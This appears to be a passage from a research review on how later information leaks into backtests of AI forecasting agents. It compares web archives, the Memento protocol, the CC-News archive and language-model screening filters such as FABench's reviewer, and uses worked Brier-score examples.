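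*OracleProto* (2026), a framework for running backtests, reports leakage in 137 of 10,000 search results (1.37%). This leakage remained after the framework's own filter, so the rate doesn't describe an ordinary date filter. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 cases and found no others in a sample of 1,000 of the remaining results. The rate covers only facts about events dated after the cutoff, so it would exclude a figure for an earlier month that was corrected after the cutoff.

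Wang and colleagues found more leakage when they used Serper with a date filter for FABench's forecast date of 1 July 2026. A language model withheld 16.0% of the pages because they disclosed later information. The model ignored advertisements, lists of recommended articles and other material around the main text, so the rate excludes leaks like the North Korea headline beside an old article. The rate also counts a page each time a search returned it, which gives more weight to pages that were returned often. The studies' definitions and methods differ too much for their rates to be combined into one estimate.

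### Revised, misdated and undated pages

Neither of the two main studies shows how much of the leakage comes from revised pages, because both check only whether a page's current text contains later information. A page that does is counted the same way whether the publisher rewrote an old page, put a new headline beside it, or posted the whole page after the forecast date.

El Lahib and colleagues give one example each of updated pages, related-content boxes, unreliable dates and telling omissions, but don't count how often each occurs. If the judge made no errors, publishers revised at most 33.2% of the Google pages to add later information, because that is the share of pages that contained any. The share revised for any reason could be higher, because a corrected news story or restated account may contain no later event.

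The fall in rates from 2021 to 2025 doesn't separate the causes either. Revisions would produce this decline because older pages have had more time to collect them, but so would misdating, because a search for an older date has more later pages that the engine could misdate. Boxes of current headlines would add a roughly constant rate in every year, since today's news is later than all of the forecast dates.

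In the test by Tao and colleagues, an undated Exa result might be an old page with new text or a page created after the forecast date. The kinds of results that leaked suggest that both occurred. A company normally posts its earnings release as a new page, while a log of product changes is typically a single page that is updated over time. A final score could appear on either kind of page.

A study of revised pages would take a random sample of date-filtered search results and look for each page's text as of the forecast date. It would then sort the leaking pages into those whose main text changed, those where only the surrounding material changed, and those that did not yet exist on that date. Pages with no recoverable early version would form a separate group, because guessing why they leak would bias the counts. The study would also report how many questions have answers that leak only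 through revised pages, because a revised page does no extra harm if a misdated page reveals the same answer.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers would forecast each question three times and change only the revised pages. Let $B_T$ be the Brier score with their current text, $B_t$ the score with their text on the forecast date, and $B_0$ the score without them. Then

$$B_0 - B_T = (B_0 - B_t) + (B_t - B_T).$$

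The last term is the false improvement due to later revisions. The term before it is the accuracy a forecaster loses when researchers discard the revised pages instead of recovering their earlier text. If a forecaster scored 0.24 without the pages, 0.21 with their old text and 0.12 with their current text, later revisions would account for 0.09 of the 0.12 improvement and useful old evidence for 0.03.

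The experiment on 93 questions measured something closer to the total on the left, with all kinds of leaking pages combined. A page that didn't exist on the forecast date has no old text to test, so the whole difference is leakage.

### Whether leakage changes the order of systems

If every system gained equally from leakage, a backtest could still show which one is best. But systems that open more pages have more chances to find the answer. If each page has a probability $p$ of revealing it, independently of the others, a system that opens $n$ pages finds the answer with probability

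$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose two systems each have a 1% chance ($p$) of finding the answer on any page they open. The first opens five pages per question and would have a Brier score of 0.20 without leakage. The second opens 40 and would score 0.22. They find the answer on about 5% and 33% of questions, respectively. If both score 0.129 on those questions, their averages become 0.197 and 0.190, so the worse forecaster ranks first.

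Real systems differ at least this much in how they search. When Wang and colleagues ran agents with only the screened web search, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's searches led to 71,452 page reviews and Claude Opus 5.5's to 8,983. The reviewer withheld 12,692 pages from DeepSeek's agent (about 44 per question) and 1,202 from Claude's (about 4). Without the reviewer, DeepSeek's agent would have had far more opportunities than Claude's to find the answers.

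In runs that combined the screened web with the news archive, models that read more pages also gained more from searching (rank correlation 0.83 across the eight models). That gain probably reflects real research. In an unscreened backtest, however, the same pattern could come from good research or leaked answers, and it would be impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

Systems may also differ in how well they use an answer once they find it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines agents that search the web for answers to ordinary test questions. On one set of medical questions, accuracy rose from 80% when the agents first retrieved the answer to 88.7% at the end. Some websites listed the answer options in a different order, which misled the agents until they had reasoned for another turn or two. An agent that keeps working after it finds a leak may gain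 more from it.

An experiment by Chai and colleagues comes closest to testing reordering. They ran five models on 61 questions with unrestricted web access and again with a filter against later information. Their scores range from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Model | Without the filter | With the filter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1 | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| GLM-5 | 67.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
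| GPT-5.4-medium | 64.4 | 33.1 | 31.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 27.1 | 33.5 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 47.8 | 22.8 | 25.0 |

The losses differ by more than 11 points, but only GLM-5 and GPT-5.4-medium change places, and their scores are close enough that the swap may be due to variation between runs. This is some evidence that heavy leakage can leave a ranking mostly unchanged, at least among models that use the same tools. The result may not hold for date-filtered search. In the unfiltered runs, every model could find many answers on the current web, whereas a leaky date filter may favour the systems that search hardest.

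Leakage has changed a ranking in another field. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) examines methods for predicting how networks change over time. On all three datasets with daily data, removing later information changed which of the four methods and variants ranked first. Some of the differences between scores were as small as 0.003, so a small change could alter the order. These methods don't search the web, and the result shows only that leakage can change a ranking when scores are close.

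None of these experiments compares how the same forecasting agents rank when they use ordinary date-filtered pages and when they use pages free of later information. Wang and colleagues already have the questions, the agents and a record of each agent's searches. They could repeat their web-search runs with the reviewer switched off to see whether the agents that open the most pages move up the ranking.

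## Archived copies of web pages

When a publisher keeps no public history of a page, a web archive may still have its earlier text. The best-known archive, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, has saved pages since 1996. A crawler visits a page, saves what the publisher's server returns and records the time. Each later visit adds a copy instead of replacing the earlier ones.

If a crawler saved a text before the forecast date, the text was public by then. This holds whatever date the page displays, and for the many pages that display none. For example, a copy of the election tracker saved before 18 November 2021 could not have reported Finland's accession to NATO, however the page was revised later. Headlines beside an article are also free of later facts if the crawler saved them in the same file.

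The capture date of an archived copy is only the latest date on which its text can have become public. The text in a copy from 5 March may have been added that morning or a year earlier. A copy captured after the forecast date may therefore contain text that was already public on that date, but a researcher usually has to leave it out because nothing shows that the text is old enough.

### One page with two captures

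Suppose the question is whether a new railway line will open by 30 June, and the forecast date is noon on 10 March. The transport ministry has a web page about the line, and an archive has two copies of that page.

| Time | Event | What the researcher knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Publication date on the page | Only what the ministry declares |
| 3 March, noon | First capture: the line will open in May | Certain |
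| Unknown | The ministry changes the text | It happened between the two captures |
| 10 March, noon | Forecast date | Chosen by the researcher |
| 20 March, noon | Second capture: the opening has moved to the autumn | Certain |

The May plan was public by 3 March, but the ministry may have named a different month in January. The postponement was public by 20 March. The copies do not show whether the page gave the May plan or the postponement on 10 March.

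The researcher should give the forecaster the first copy. If the ministry announced the postponement on 15 March, this is probably what a reader would have found on the forecast date. If the ministry announced it on 7 March, the forecaster gets an outdated plan even though the postponement was already public. A forecaster that relies on the plan and gives an 80% chance of opening by 30 June will score 0.64 when the line stays closed. Given the postponement, the same forecaster might have given 3% and scored 0.0009. The second copy would produce that excellent score even if the postponement was announced five days after the forecast.

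If the edit was equally likely at any moment between the captures, the chance that it came before the forecast date is 7/17, or about 41%, which is far too low to justify using the second copy.

Other evidence can reduce the uncertainty. If an archive saved a news article about the postponement on 8 March, the postponement was knowable by then, and the researcher can give the forecaster that article. The second copy may also carry a modification date of 7 March. If that date is true, the whole text was public by then, but the researcher is again relying on the publisher for the date. If both copies had contained the same text, the page would very probably have read the same on 10 March, unless someone had changed it and then changed it back.

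### Finding a copy in the Wayback Machine

1. Write the forecast date in UTC as a 14-digit number, which is the format of the archive's time stamps. The first moment of 18 November 2021 is 20211118000000.
2. Request the list of captures for the page's address. If the publisher has moved the page, request the list for its old address as well.
3. Remove every capture with a time stamp later than the forecast date, and take the latest of those that remain.
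4. Open the copy and check that it contains the page, not an error message or a login form. If it doesn't, go back to the capture before it.
5. Save the original file with its address and time stamp.

Popular pages have very long lists of captures. The archive has more than 170,000 copies of CNN's home page made between April 2015 and September 2022. A list can be shortened, but this may hide the last copy from before the forecast date. Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service, explains how to show only one capture per hour, and its calendar pages do this by default. For a forecast dated 2.50 p.m., the shortened list might include a capture from 2.05 and omit one from 2.45.

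Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine APIs* (2013) documents a quicker service that takes an address and a date and returns the "closest" copy. The documentation does not limit the result to earlier copies, so the copy returned can be later than the date requested. In its example, a request for 1 January 2006 returns a copy saved at 6.43 that morning, which is almost seven hours too late for a forecast made at the start of that day.

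For the railway page, a request for noon on 10 March should return the right copy, because the first capture was made seven days earlier and the second ten days later. If the forecast date is two days later, the distances become nine and eight days, and the closest copy is the one with the postponement. A program that requests the closest copy must compare the copy's time stamp with the forecast date. If the copy was made after that date, the program needs the full list of captures, since an earlier one may exist. Arquivo.pt's *URL search*, the documentation of a Portuguese web archive, describes a similar option that sorts captures by their distance from a given time.

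The archive may have a copy of a page even when a search returns nothing. According to the Internet Archive, an empty result can also mean that the page is currently inaccessible. Sites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. According to a comment in the code of wayback, a Python package for using the archive, one of the archive's two capture lists follows robots.txt and the other ignores it. A page missing from the first list may therefore appear in the second.

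### The Memento protocol

Each archive lists captures in its own way, but the Memento standard lets one program request old pages from many archives. Jones and colleagues, whose wiki extension supports Memento, wrote in 2014 that all major public web archives supported the standard.

The protocol gives separate names to the current page (the original resource), a dated copy (a memento), the list of copies (a TimeMap) and the service that picks one of them (a TimeGate). In the usual exchange, a program first contacts the original page or an archive to learn the address of a TimeGate. It then sends the TimeGate a request with the date it wants:

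```
Accept-Datetime: Thu, 18 Nov 2021 00:00:00 GMT
```

The TimeGate redirects the program to a copy, and the response with that copy includes its capture date:

```
Memento-Datetime: Sat, 20 Nov 2021 07:15:00 GMT
```

In this invented exchange, the copy is two days too late for the NATO question, even though the exchange follows the standard. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) points out that the standard does not prescribe how to choose the best copy, and that a common choice is the one closest to the requested time. For a backtest, it is safer to request the TimeMap and select the last copy before the forecast date.

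Searching several archives can fill gaps, although the Internet Archive has most of the copies, at least for large sites. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) reports that in November 2022 the Wayback Machine had 483,611 copies of CNN's home page from after 24 April 2015, Archive-It had 35,941, archive.today had 3,276 and the Library of Congress had 1,666. A smaller archive can still be useful if it has a copy from just before the forecast date.

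### Copies without the article

A crawler saves whatever the server returns, which may be an error message, a subscription notice or a request to accept cookies. Web servers send a status code with each response, and 200 means the request succeeded. Keeping only captures with this code removes many errors but not all. Jones and colleagues mention, for example, that MediaWiki can send an error message with the code 200.

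An archived copy of a paywalled article may contain only the headline and the first paragraphs. That text was public and belongs in the backtest, but a forecaster with a subscription could have read the rest. The researcher has to decide whether the backtest should imitate a subscriber, in which case the copy is missing information that was available at the time.

An archived copy can also depend on the crawler's location. CNN sends visitors from outside the United States to its international edition, so an archive that crawls from another country will probably save a different front page. Both editions were public, but a researcher comparing copies from two archives could mistake the different edition for an edit.

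Comparing a copy with the ones saved just before and after it catches many of these failures. If an article has 900 words in April and June but 40 in May, the May copy is probably an error page or a notice. A program can make this check without using the question or its outcome, so the outcome doesn't affect which copies it keeps.

### Page parts from different times

A web page normally consists of an HTML file and many other files, such as images, style sheets and scripts. A crawler may fetch these files hours or months apart. When someone opens an archived page, the Wayback Machine assembles it from the copies it has and labels the whole page with the capture date of the HTML. If it has no copy of a file from that moment, it uses the copy closest in time, which can be earlier or later.

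Ainsworth and colleagues illustrate the result with a weather forecast page from 9 December 2004, which has 128 embedded parts. The archived copies of these parts date from 1.8 months before the HTML to 8.1 years after it, and 34 parts have no copy. The archived page combines a satellite image of clear skies, saved nine months later, with symbols for cloud and rain that the crawler saved within hours of the HTML, so it shows a conflicting forecast that no visitor ever saw.

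Ainsworth and colleagues call a part coherent if it already existed in its saved form when the crawler captured the HTML. A part saved later can still be coherent. Let $T_0$ be the capture date of the HTML, $T_i$ the capture date of part $i$, and $L_i$ the date on which, according to the publisher's server, that part last changed. If

$$L_i \le T_0 < T_i,$$

the part had its saved form before the crawler fetched the HTML, so the late capture does no harm. If $T_0 < L_i$, the part changed afterwards and does not belong in the page. When the server gave no such date, a part saved later is probably wrong, because servers tend to omit the date for content that they generate on request.

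*Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) found that at most 38.7% of the archived pages were coherent, and at most 17.9% were both coherent and complete. Combining copies from several archives filled in some missing parts but made the pages less coherent.

These figures are not rates of date leakage. A backtest only needs each part to have been public by the forecast date $t$, so the researcher can accept part $i$ if

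$$T_i \le t \quad\text{or}\quad L_i \le t.$$

If the crawler saved a page's HTML on 1 March and a chart on 5 March, the archived page may be incoherent, but neither file leaks later facts into a forecast dated 10 March. Many of the files saved at a different time from the HTML are logos, advertisements and style sheets, which a text-only forecaster does not use.

An archived page can show text from after its capture date if a script loads the text. Some sites send an almost empty HTML file with a script that loads the stories from separate files. CNN began to build most of its home page this way on 24 April 2015. The Internet Archive's usual crawler did not run such scripts, so it saved the HTML every day but the story files only occasionally. Weigle and colleagues found that a copy of the home page from 1 November 2015 displays stories from 6 January 2016 below the main story.

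The main story on an archived page can also be newer than the date on the copy. In a sample of 600 copies dated between September 2015 and July 2016, 45 had the same top headline, "Fear is not strength", from the Democratic convention of July 2016. In a backtest, a forecaster given a question from September 2015 about the presidential nominations could have opened a copy labelled with that month and read news from the convention.

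For the stories just below the top of the page, Weigle and colleagues counted how many copies would display text saved at a different time from the HTML:

| Period | Copies of the home page | More than 2 hours apart | More than 24 hours apart | More than 48 hours apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2015 to 21 July 2016 | 17,017 | 98% | 89% | 83% |
| 21 July 2016 to 23 September 2022 | 154,917 | 44% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

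The stories could be older or newer than the HTML, and only copies with newer stories leak later facts. In the first period, the daily average difference reached 90 days. It fell sharply once the archive began saving the story files often. Even in the second period, 44% of copies were more than two hours off, long enough for breaking news to change. CNN's home page is one of the most heavily archived pages on the web, so a page that uses the same technique but that the archive visits only every few months could have much larger differences.

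The Wayback Machine's "About this capture" panel lists the parts of a page with their capture dates. When Weigle and colleagues examined it, the panel left out files in JSON, a data format many sites use to deliver their text. The panel could therefore show nothing wrong on a page whose stories were captured months after the page itself.

A script in an archived page can request content from today's web. *Adapting the Hypercube Model to Archive Deferred Representations and Their Descendants* (2016) calls such content a "zombie" resource. An archived election page might contain a script that loads the vote count from a broadcaster's server. If the request succeeds, the forecaster sees the final count in a page archived before the election.

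It is safest to read the original HTML without running its scripts. Adding `id_` after the time stamp in a Wayback Machine address returns the HTML without the archive's changes. All text in that file was there when the archive captured the page. If the file contains almost no text, the page probably loads its stories separately. On the CNN pages that loaded everything by script, Weigle and colleagues found at most 15 words that looked like ordinary text. The researcher can then look for the story files and accept only those saved before the forecast date.

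For new captures, a crawler that runs the page in a browser saves the HTML and the story files together. The Internet Archive's "Save Page Now", archive.today and Perma.cc all do this, but the method is too slow for crawling whole sites.

### How much the archives cover

For Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), researchers checked a sample of web addresses against the live web and the Wayback Machine:

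| | In the Wayback Machine | Not in the Wayback Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Still on the live web | 56% | 18% |
| Gone from the live web | 16% | About 10% |

The Wayback Machine had copies of 72% of the pages in the sample, including about three fifths of those that had disappeared. Copies of the lost pages are useful in a backtest because a forecaster could have read those pages at the time, but a search of today's web can't return them.

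The 72% figure is too optimistic for a backtest because it counts pages with an archived copy from any time, even years after the forecast date. The researchers also checked only status codes, not the contents, so some of the copies may be error messages. Other archives would add a few pages. A backtest needs the share of pages with a readable copy from before the forecast date, and for revised pages that copy also has to be close to that date.

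### Publishers that block the archive

The Internet Archive's coverage of news is getting worse because publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive. Reddit barred the Wayback Machine in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the Guardian, the New York Times, the Financial Times and many Gannett newspapers were blocking the Internet Archive or limiting its access. The Atlantic has since confirmed that it blocks the archive too, according to the Internet Archive.

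Restrictions on the archive's access extend well beyond a few national newspapers. Fortune cites a count by Wired of 241 sites that block the archive's crawler, including 23 news organisations. In May, Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local news sites in the United States that limit the archive's access. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) describes this as a rapid rise, but the two counts can't give a growth rate because the newer one may partly reflect a search of more local sites.

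Publishers also restrict the archive in different ways. The New York Times told Nieman Lab that it blocks the archive's crawler, according to Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*. This stops new captures. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the Guardian limits access to its articles but leaves its home and topic pages available. A researcher may then find the headlines from the forecast date but not the stories under them. If a publisher also has its articles removed from the archive's public interface, copies made before the restriction become unavailable too.

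These counts don't measure the share of news articles that the archive now misses. A blocked national newspaper may publish more in a day than a small local site does in a month. Other outlets often report the same facts, so the loss is probably greatest for local events and exclusive reporting.

The timing of the restrictions is bad for backtests of new models, which need forecast dates after the end of a model's training data. The developers say the training data ends in April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and in June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, and many of the restrictions were already in place by then.

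### Common Crawl's news collection and FABench

Researchers can also use an existing crawl. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes large crawls of the web, has offered a separate collection of news pages called CC-News since 2016. Its crawler visits news sites continuously, and each page comes with a capture date.

Wang and colleagues built FABench's news archive from this collection. They took the English pages saved from 1 September 2025 up to the forecast date of 1 July 2026, which gave 20,071,726 captures, or roughly 66,000 a day.

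Common Crawl saved all of these pages before the forecast date, so nobody has to check them for later information. The collection does not depend on the forecasting questions, so researchers can choose a forecast date afterwards, within the period it covers. The search program ranks documents using only the text in the archive, and the same query always returns the same results. But the archive preserves an article only as it was when the crawler saved it. If that was ten minutes after publication, the archive may lack updates from the following hours, even though they were public on the forecast date.

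Wang and colleagues tested eight models without search, with the archive alone, with a screened search of the live web, and with both. They report the scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Converted back to Brier scores, the results for three of the models are:

| Model | No search | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.176 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
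| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |

Across all eight models, the archive alone gave about four fifths of the improvement that both sources gave together, so most of the benefit of searching did not depend on pages that could leak later information. The screened web did slightly better than the archive for every model. Some of that lead may come from later information that the screening missed, and some from pages that the archive lacks.

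In an earlier run with a forecast date of 1 March 2026, access to the archive worsened DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score on 232 questions from 0.211 to 0.225. That run used an earlier version of the system and allowed only 20 searches or page views per question, compared with 100 in the later run. On 300 other questions from prediction markets, access to the archive improved the scores of all three models that Wang and colleagues tested.

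CC-News contains few pages from companies, regulators and government agencies. In the main run, adding the web to the archive helped most on questions about technology, health and culture, so this gap seems to have mattered most there. Such questions often ask whether a product launch, a drug approval or a film release will happen as planned, and the best evidence may be on the company's or regulator's site.

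Missing evidence can also improve a score. One question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September. No launch took place. With the archive alone, every model gave a probability of at most 40%. With the screened web, four of the models raised their forecasts to between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a possible launch window relayed on social media and gave it more weight than newer official guidance. This rumour was public on the forecast date but missing from the archive, which partly explains why the models forecast better with the archive alone.

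## Screening today's pages for later information

A third kind of remedy, besides revision histories and archived copies, is to screen live search results, as FABench does. The forecaster searches the live web, and a language model removes whatever looks too recent before the forecaster reads it. The forecaster can therefore use company sites, regulators' pages and small publications that no archive copied in time.

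A perfect screen would pass a page $d$ only if

$$x_d(T) = x_d(t),$$

that is, if its text at the time of the test is the same as on the forecast date. Chai and colleagues set out much the same ideal for their system, Agentic Time Machine, but consider it impractical to check directly. A screening model therefore looks for signs of later information in the present text. An edit that leaves no such sign gets through, for example when a newspaper corrects a poll figure without a notice.

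### Two designs

Agentic Time Machine checks search results and opened pages separately:

1. The forecaster sends a query, and Google returns up to ten results with titles, snippets and sometimes dates.
2. A language model, Kimi-K2.5, receives the results along with the question, the true answer and the forecast date. It drops a result that has a clear date outside the allowed period, gives the answer, or describes the outcome as already settled.
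3. The forecaster gets the remaining results, with no notice that any are missing.
4. If the forecaster opens a page, a second model, GPT-5.2, reads up to about 12,000 characters of it, again with the question and answer. It blocks the page if the text states or strongly implies the answer, or contains a clear date later than the forecast date. A page with no clear date passes unless it gives away the answer.
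5. In place of a blocked page, the forecaster gets a message that access is restricted.

Wang and colleagues designed FABench's reviewer to judge timing alone:

1. The system searches Google with a date filter, which only narrows the list of candidates.
2. It rejects pages from 14 prediction-market sites, because market prices would tell the forecaster what other people expect. It then fetches the present text of each remaining page.
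3. The reviewer, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, receives the forecast date and the page's address, title, date and text. It never receives the question or the answer.
4. It removes material around the article, such as recommended stories and live widgets.
5. It decides whether the rest is consistent with publication before the forecast date, contains later information, or has unclear timing. If in doubt, it can run two searches and read three other pages, none of which reach the forecaster.
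6. Only pages in the first group pass. The forecaster sees sentences copied from the page instead of the search engine's snippet, which may reflect later events. A withheld page produces the same error as one that fails to load.

The two sets of rules lead to different results for several kinds of page:

| Page | Agentic Time Machine | FABench |
|---|---|---|
| Match report dated after the forecast date | Blocks it | Withholds it |
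| Old article with a newer headline beside it | Blocks the whole page if the fetched text includes the headline | Removes the headline and passes the article |
| Correct prediction published before the forecast date | May block it for implying the answer | Passes it |
| Page of unclear date that does not give the answer | Passes it | Withholds it |
| Article corrected without a trace | Passes it | Passes it |

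If an article from June has a new paragraph about July, FABench's reviewer withholds the whole article instead of cutting only that paragraph, since the remaining text could still hint at what happened.

### Evidence for the answer-aware filter

The main evidence that Agentic Time Machine blocks leaks is the fall of 25 to 37 points in models' scores described earlier. Scores fell most, by 30 to 50 points, on questions that ask for a number or an open-ended answer, and by 10 to 28 points on questions with only a few options. Blocking leaks should produce this pattern, because a match winner is much easier to guess than a share price to the cent.

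Scores would also fall if the filter removed good evidence along with the leaks. The filter did leave some useful material, since models with filtered search scored 13 to 25 points higher than the same models without search, but part of that gain could come from leaks the filter missed. The filter's instructions also mention a date range set in Google, so Google's date filter may account for some of the drop in scores.

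Chai and colleagues also compared filtered backtests with scores on FutureX, a live competition in which nobody yet knows the answers. The correlation across 11 runs was 0.92. The runs come from only five methods, four of which use the same underlying model, so this is much less evidence than 11 independent systems would provide. A high correlation also doesn't show that the backtest scores are at the right level, because it would stay the same if leaks raised every method's score by the same amount.

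A more direct test used 150 search outputs and 150 opened pages from one run. Each was labeled, independently of the filter's decision, as something the filter should or should not block.

| | Search outputs | Opened pages |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks blocked | 24 | 41 |
| Leaks missed | 2 | 0 |
| Safe items blocked | 4 | 14 |
| Safe items passed | 120 | 95 |

The filter caught all 41 leaks on opened pages, but a quarter of the pages it blocked were safe. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate on opened pages could still be as high as about 7%. In search outputs, the filter missed two of 26 leaks, and the true miss rate could be as high as about 25%. *OracleProto* notes that Chai and colleagues report no human labels, so the reliability of the labels is also uncertain.

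One of the missed leaks involved a question about which film would be the latest number one on a weekly box-office chart on 19 March 2026. The answer was *Hoppers*. Google returned a result dated 17 April 2019, so a filter on publication dates would have passed it, but its snippet listed *Hoppers* first in the box office for 13–15 March 2026. The screening model had both the true answer and the 2026 dates, but it also passed the result. Chai and colleagues suggest that it did not connect the weekend's figures with the weekly chart.

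Whether this was a leak depends on the forecast date. Chai and colleagues treat the date in the page's address as too late, but in their examples about the Nikkei index and the Oscars, the forecast date is one day before the outcome. If the same were true here, a post from 16 March would already have been public, and the forecaster could legitimately have read it. The problem would then be that the question was too easy, which filtering pages cannot fix.

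### How knowing the answer can bias the evidence

The best-documented case of the filter wrongly blocking an article involved a question about whether the film *Bugonia* would receive an Oscar nomination for Best Picture, which it did. Two days before the announcement, Variety published predictions that included the film. The filter blocked the article because the prediction strongly implied the answer, but a forecaster at the time could have read it and reasonably treated it as evidence.

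If a filter does this often, it removes correct predictions and keeps wrong ones. Suppose that ten critics have published predictions, five that a film will be nominated and five that it will not, and the film is nominated. The filter removes three of the five correct predictions and none of the wrong ones. A forecaster that uses the share of critics predicting a nomination as its probability now gives 2/7, or about 29%, instead of 50%, and its squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.51. If the film had not been nominated, the filter would have removed three of the predictions against it, and the forecaster would have given 71%, again with an error of 0.51, so in both cases the filter makes the forecaster look worse than it is.

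Developers who tune a forecaster on such tests might also reward it for betting against the visible evidence, because the missing predictions tend to be the correct ones. The forecaster would then do well in the backtest and badly on live questions. The message about restricted access could have a similar effect, since a forecaster familiar with the rules might take a blocked page of Oscar predictions as evidence that those predictions were right.

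How serious this is depends on how many of the 14 wrongly blocked pages supported the true answer, which the validation table does not show. If most were background pages, the loss of pages would be closer to random.

There is still a reasonable case for giving the filter the answer, because some leaks are hard to recognise without it. An undated post may contain the number 53,846.87 with no explanation, and a reviewer that doesn't know this is the index's closing value on the day in question has little reason to suspect a leak. FABench would withhold the post only if its timing seemed unclear. A filter that has the answer can search for the number itself, whatever the post's date.

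Chai and colleagues also argue that letting a leaked page through does more harm than blocking a legitimate one. A forecaster that finds a leaked answer has no reason to continue its research, so the question no longer tests forecasting. If it loses a legitimate page instead, it can usually find the same information elsewhere. In the *Bugonia* case, it found predictions from other publications and the results of earlier awards.

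This argument is strong for facts that many sites repeat, such as the date of an election. It is weaker for predictions, since the filter may block the other copies for the same reason it blocked the first. The *Bugonia* example shows only that the filter does not always block them. When a question has one or two good sources, wrongly blocking one can remove most of the evidence.

A researcher can get some of the benefit of screening with the answer, without the bias, by using the answer only after the forecast. A reviewer who doesn't know the answer screens the pages during the run, and a model that knows it then checks what the forecaster read. The second check can't change the evidence the forecaster saw, but it can identify questions whose scores are suspect.

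### How reliable is FABench's reviewer?

FABench's reviewer withheld the page in 16.0% of its 302,561 reviews. This share ranged from 13.1% to 20.5% depending on the forecasting model, because different models search for different things. In practice, the forecaster loses more than the withheld pages. In a sample of 700 forecasts that combined the archive with the web, only 66% of the places reserved for web results contained a page. The rest were empty because the system had withheld or blocked a page, could not load it, or had found no result.

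The reviewing across FABench's runs cost about $1,200 in total, so cost is not a serious obstacle. Finding out how often the reviewer is wrong is harder.

Wang and colleagues had the same model review 3,087 pages from searches on 100 questions twice, once at the low reasoning effort used in the main runs and once at high effort. The two reviews gave the same decision for 95.7% of the pages. Only 14 pages, about 0.5%, passed the low-effort review but contained later information according to the high-effort review.

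This shows that more reasoning rarely changes the decision, but the decisions may still be wrong because both reviews can make the same mistake. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pages contain later information, and both reviews miss the same 50 but classify the rest correctly. The reviews would agree on every page and still let through a quarter of the leaks. Two reviews by one model are especially likely to share mistakes. If the model has no record of a company changing its chief executive in August, for example, both reviews may accept the new name as a fact from June.

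The 14 pages are only 0.5% of the total, but with about 31 pages per question, they could affect as many as 14 of the 100 questions. Probably not all of these pages would have helped a forecaster.

To measure the reviewer's accuracy, a researcher needs pages whose history is known from another source, which FABench's own archive could supply. The researcher could fetch the current versions of the archived articles, find those that have gained later facts since the capture, and count how many the reviewer withholds. The researcher could also count how many unchanged articles it withholds, to measure how often it withholds a page without good reason.

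### What the archive comparison can show

Wang and colleagues have a second argument that few leaks get through. Pages in the archive can't contain later information, so if the screened web leaked badly, forecasters should do much better with it than with the archive. They report results on the Brier Index, which is

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right).$$

A constant forecast of 50% scores 50 points, and perfect forecasts score 100. The table covers the 233 questions that all eight models answered in every setting.

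| Model | Archive only | Screened web only | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.84 | 58.91 | +1.08 (−0.14 to 2.31) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.80 | 58.69 | +0.90 (−0.90 to 2.79) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 56.61 | 58.10 | +1.50 (0.15 to 2.86) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.17 | 57.05 | +0.88 (−0.40 to 2.20) |
| Kimi K3 | 56.78 | 57.68 | +0.90 (−1.03 to 2.80) |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.93 | 56.74 | +0.81 (−0.72 to 2.40) |
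| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.24 | 55.70 | +0.46 (−1.48 to 2.50) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.84 | 51.72 | +0.88 (−1.78 to 3.40) |
| Mean | | | +0.92 (0.12 to 1.77) |

The average lead is only about 0.008 on the Brier score. The unscreened leaks that El Lahib and colleagues found on Google would very likely produce a larger difference, so the comparison is good evidence that the reviewer removes most of the harm.

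Wang and colleagues go further and say that missed leaks appear to account for at most this lead. That holds only if a leak-free web search would be at least as useful as the archive. Let $A$ be the score with the archive, $C$ the score with a leak-free version of the screened web, and $W$ the score with the actual screened web. Then

$$W - A = (C - A) + (W - C).$$

The last term is the effect of missed leaks. If the leak-free web were one point worse than the archive, leaks would have to add 1.92 points to give the observed lead of 0.92. The leak-free web could be worse because each source has pages that the other lacks. On sports questions, for instance, the average score was 1.8 points lower with the screened web than with the archive, although the interval for that difference includes zero.

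The web did best on health and culture, where it led by about 4 points, and on technology, where it led by about 3, though only the interval for health excludes zero. The archive's shortage of pages from companies and regulators would explain this pattern, but so could missed leaks, because companies keep their product pages up to date.

Forecasts on 16 of the 233 questions were consistently better with the screened web, when chance alone would give about four such questions. The 16 include whether the model Kimi K3 would come out by the end of July and which series would win an Emmy. If each missed leak of an answer improves the Brier score by 0.113, as in the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, leaks on about 7% of the questions, or about 16, would explain the screened web's whole lead. The match between the two counts is a coincidence. FABench logs every page with the screening decision,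 so someone could check what the forecasters read on the 16 improved questions for later facts.

### A strict filter without the answer

*OracleProto* tests a filter that does not see the question or answer but is much stricter than FABench's. It drops any result that mentions an event, a schedule or speculation about a time after the forecast date, as well as any unclear case. It would drop a June article that says a vote will take place in July, although the article was already public in June.

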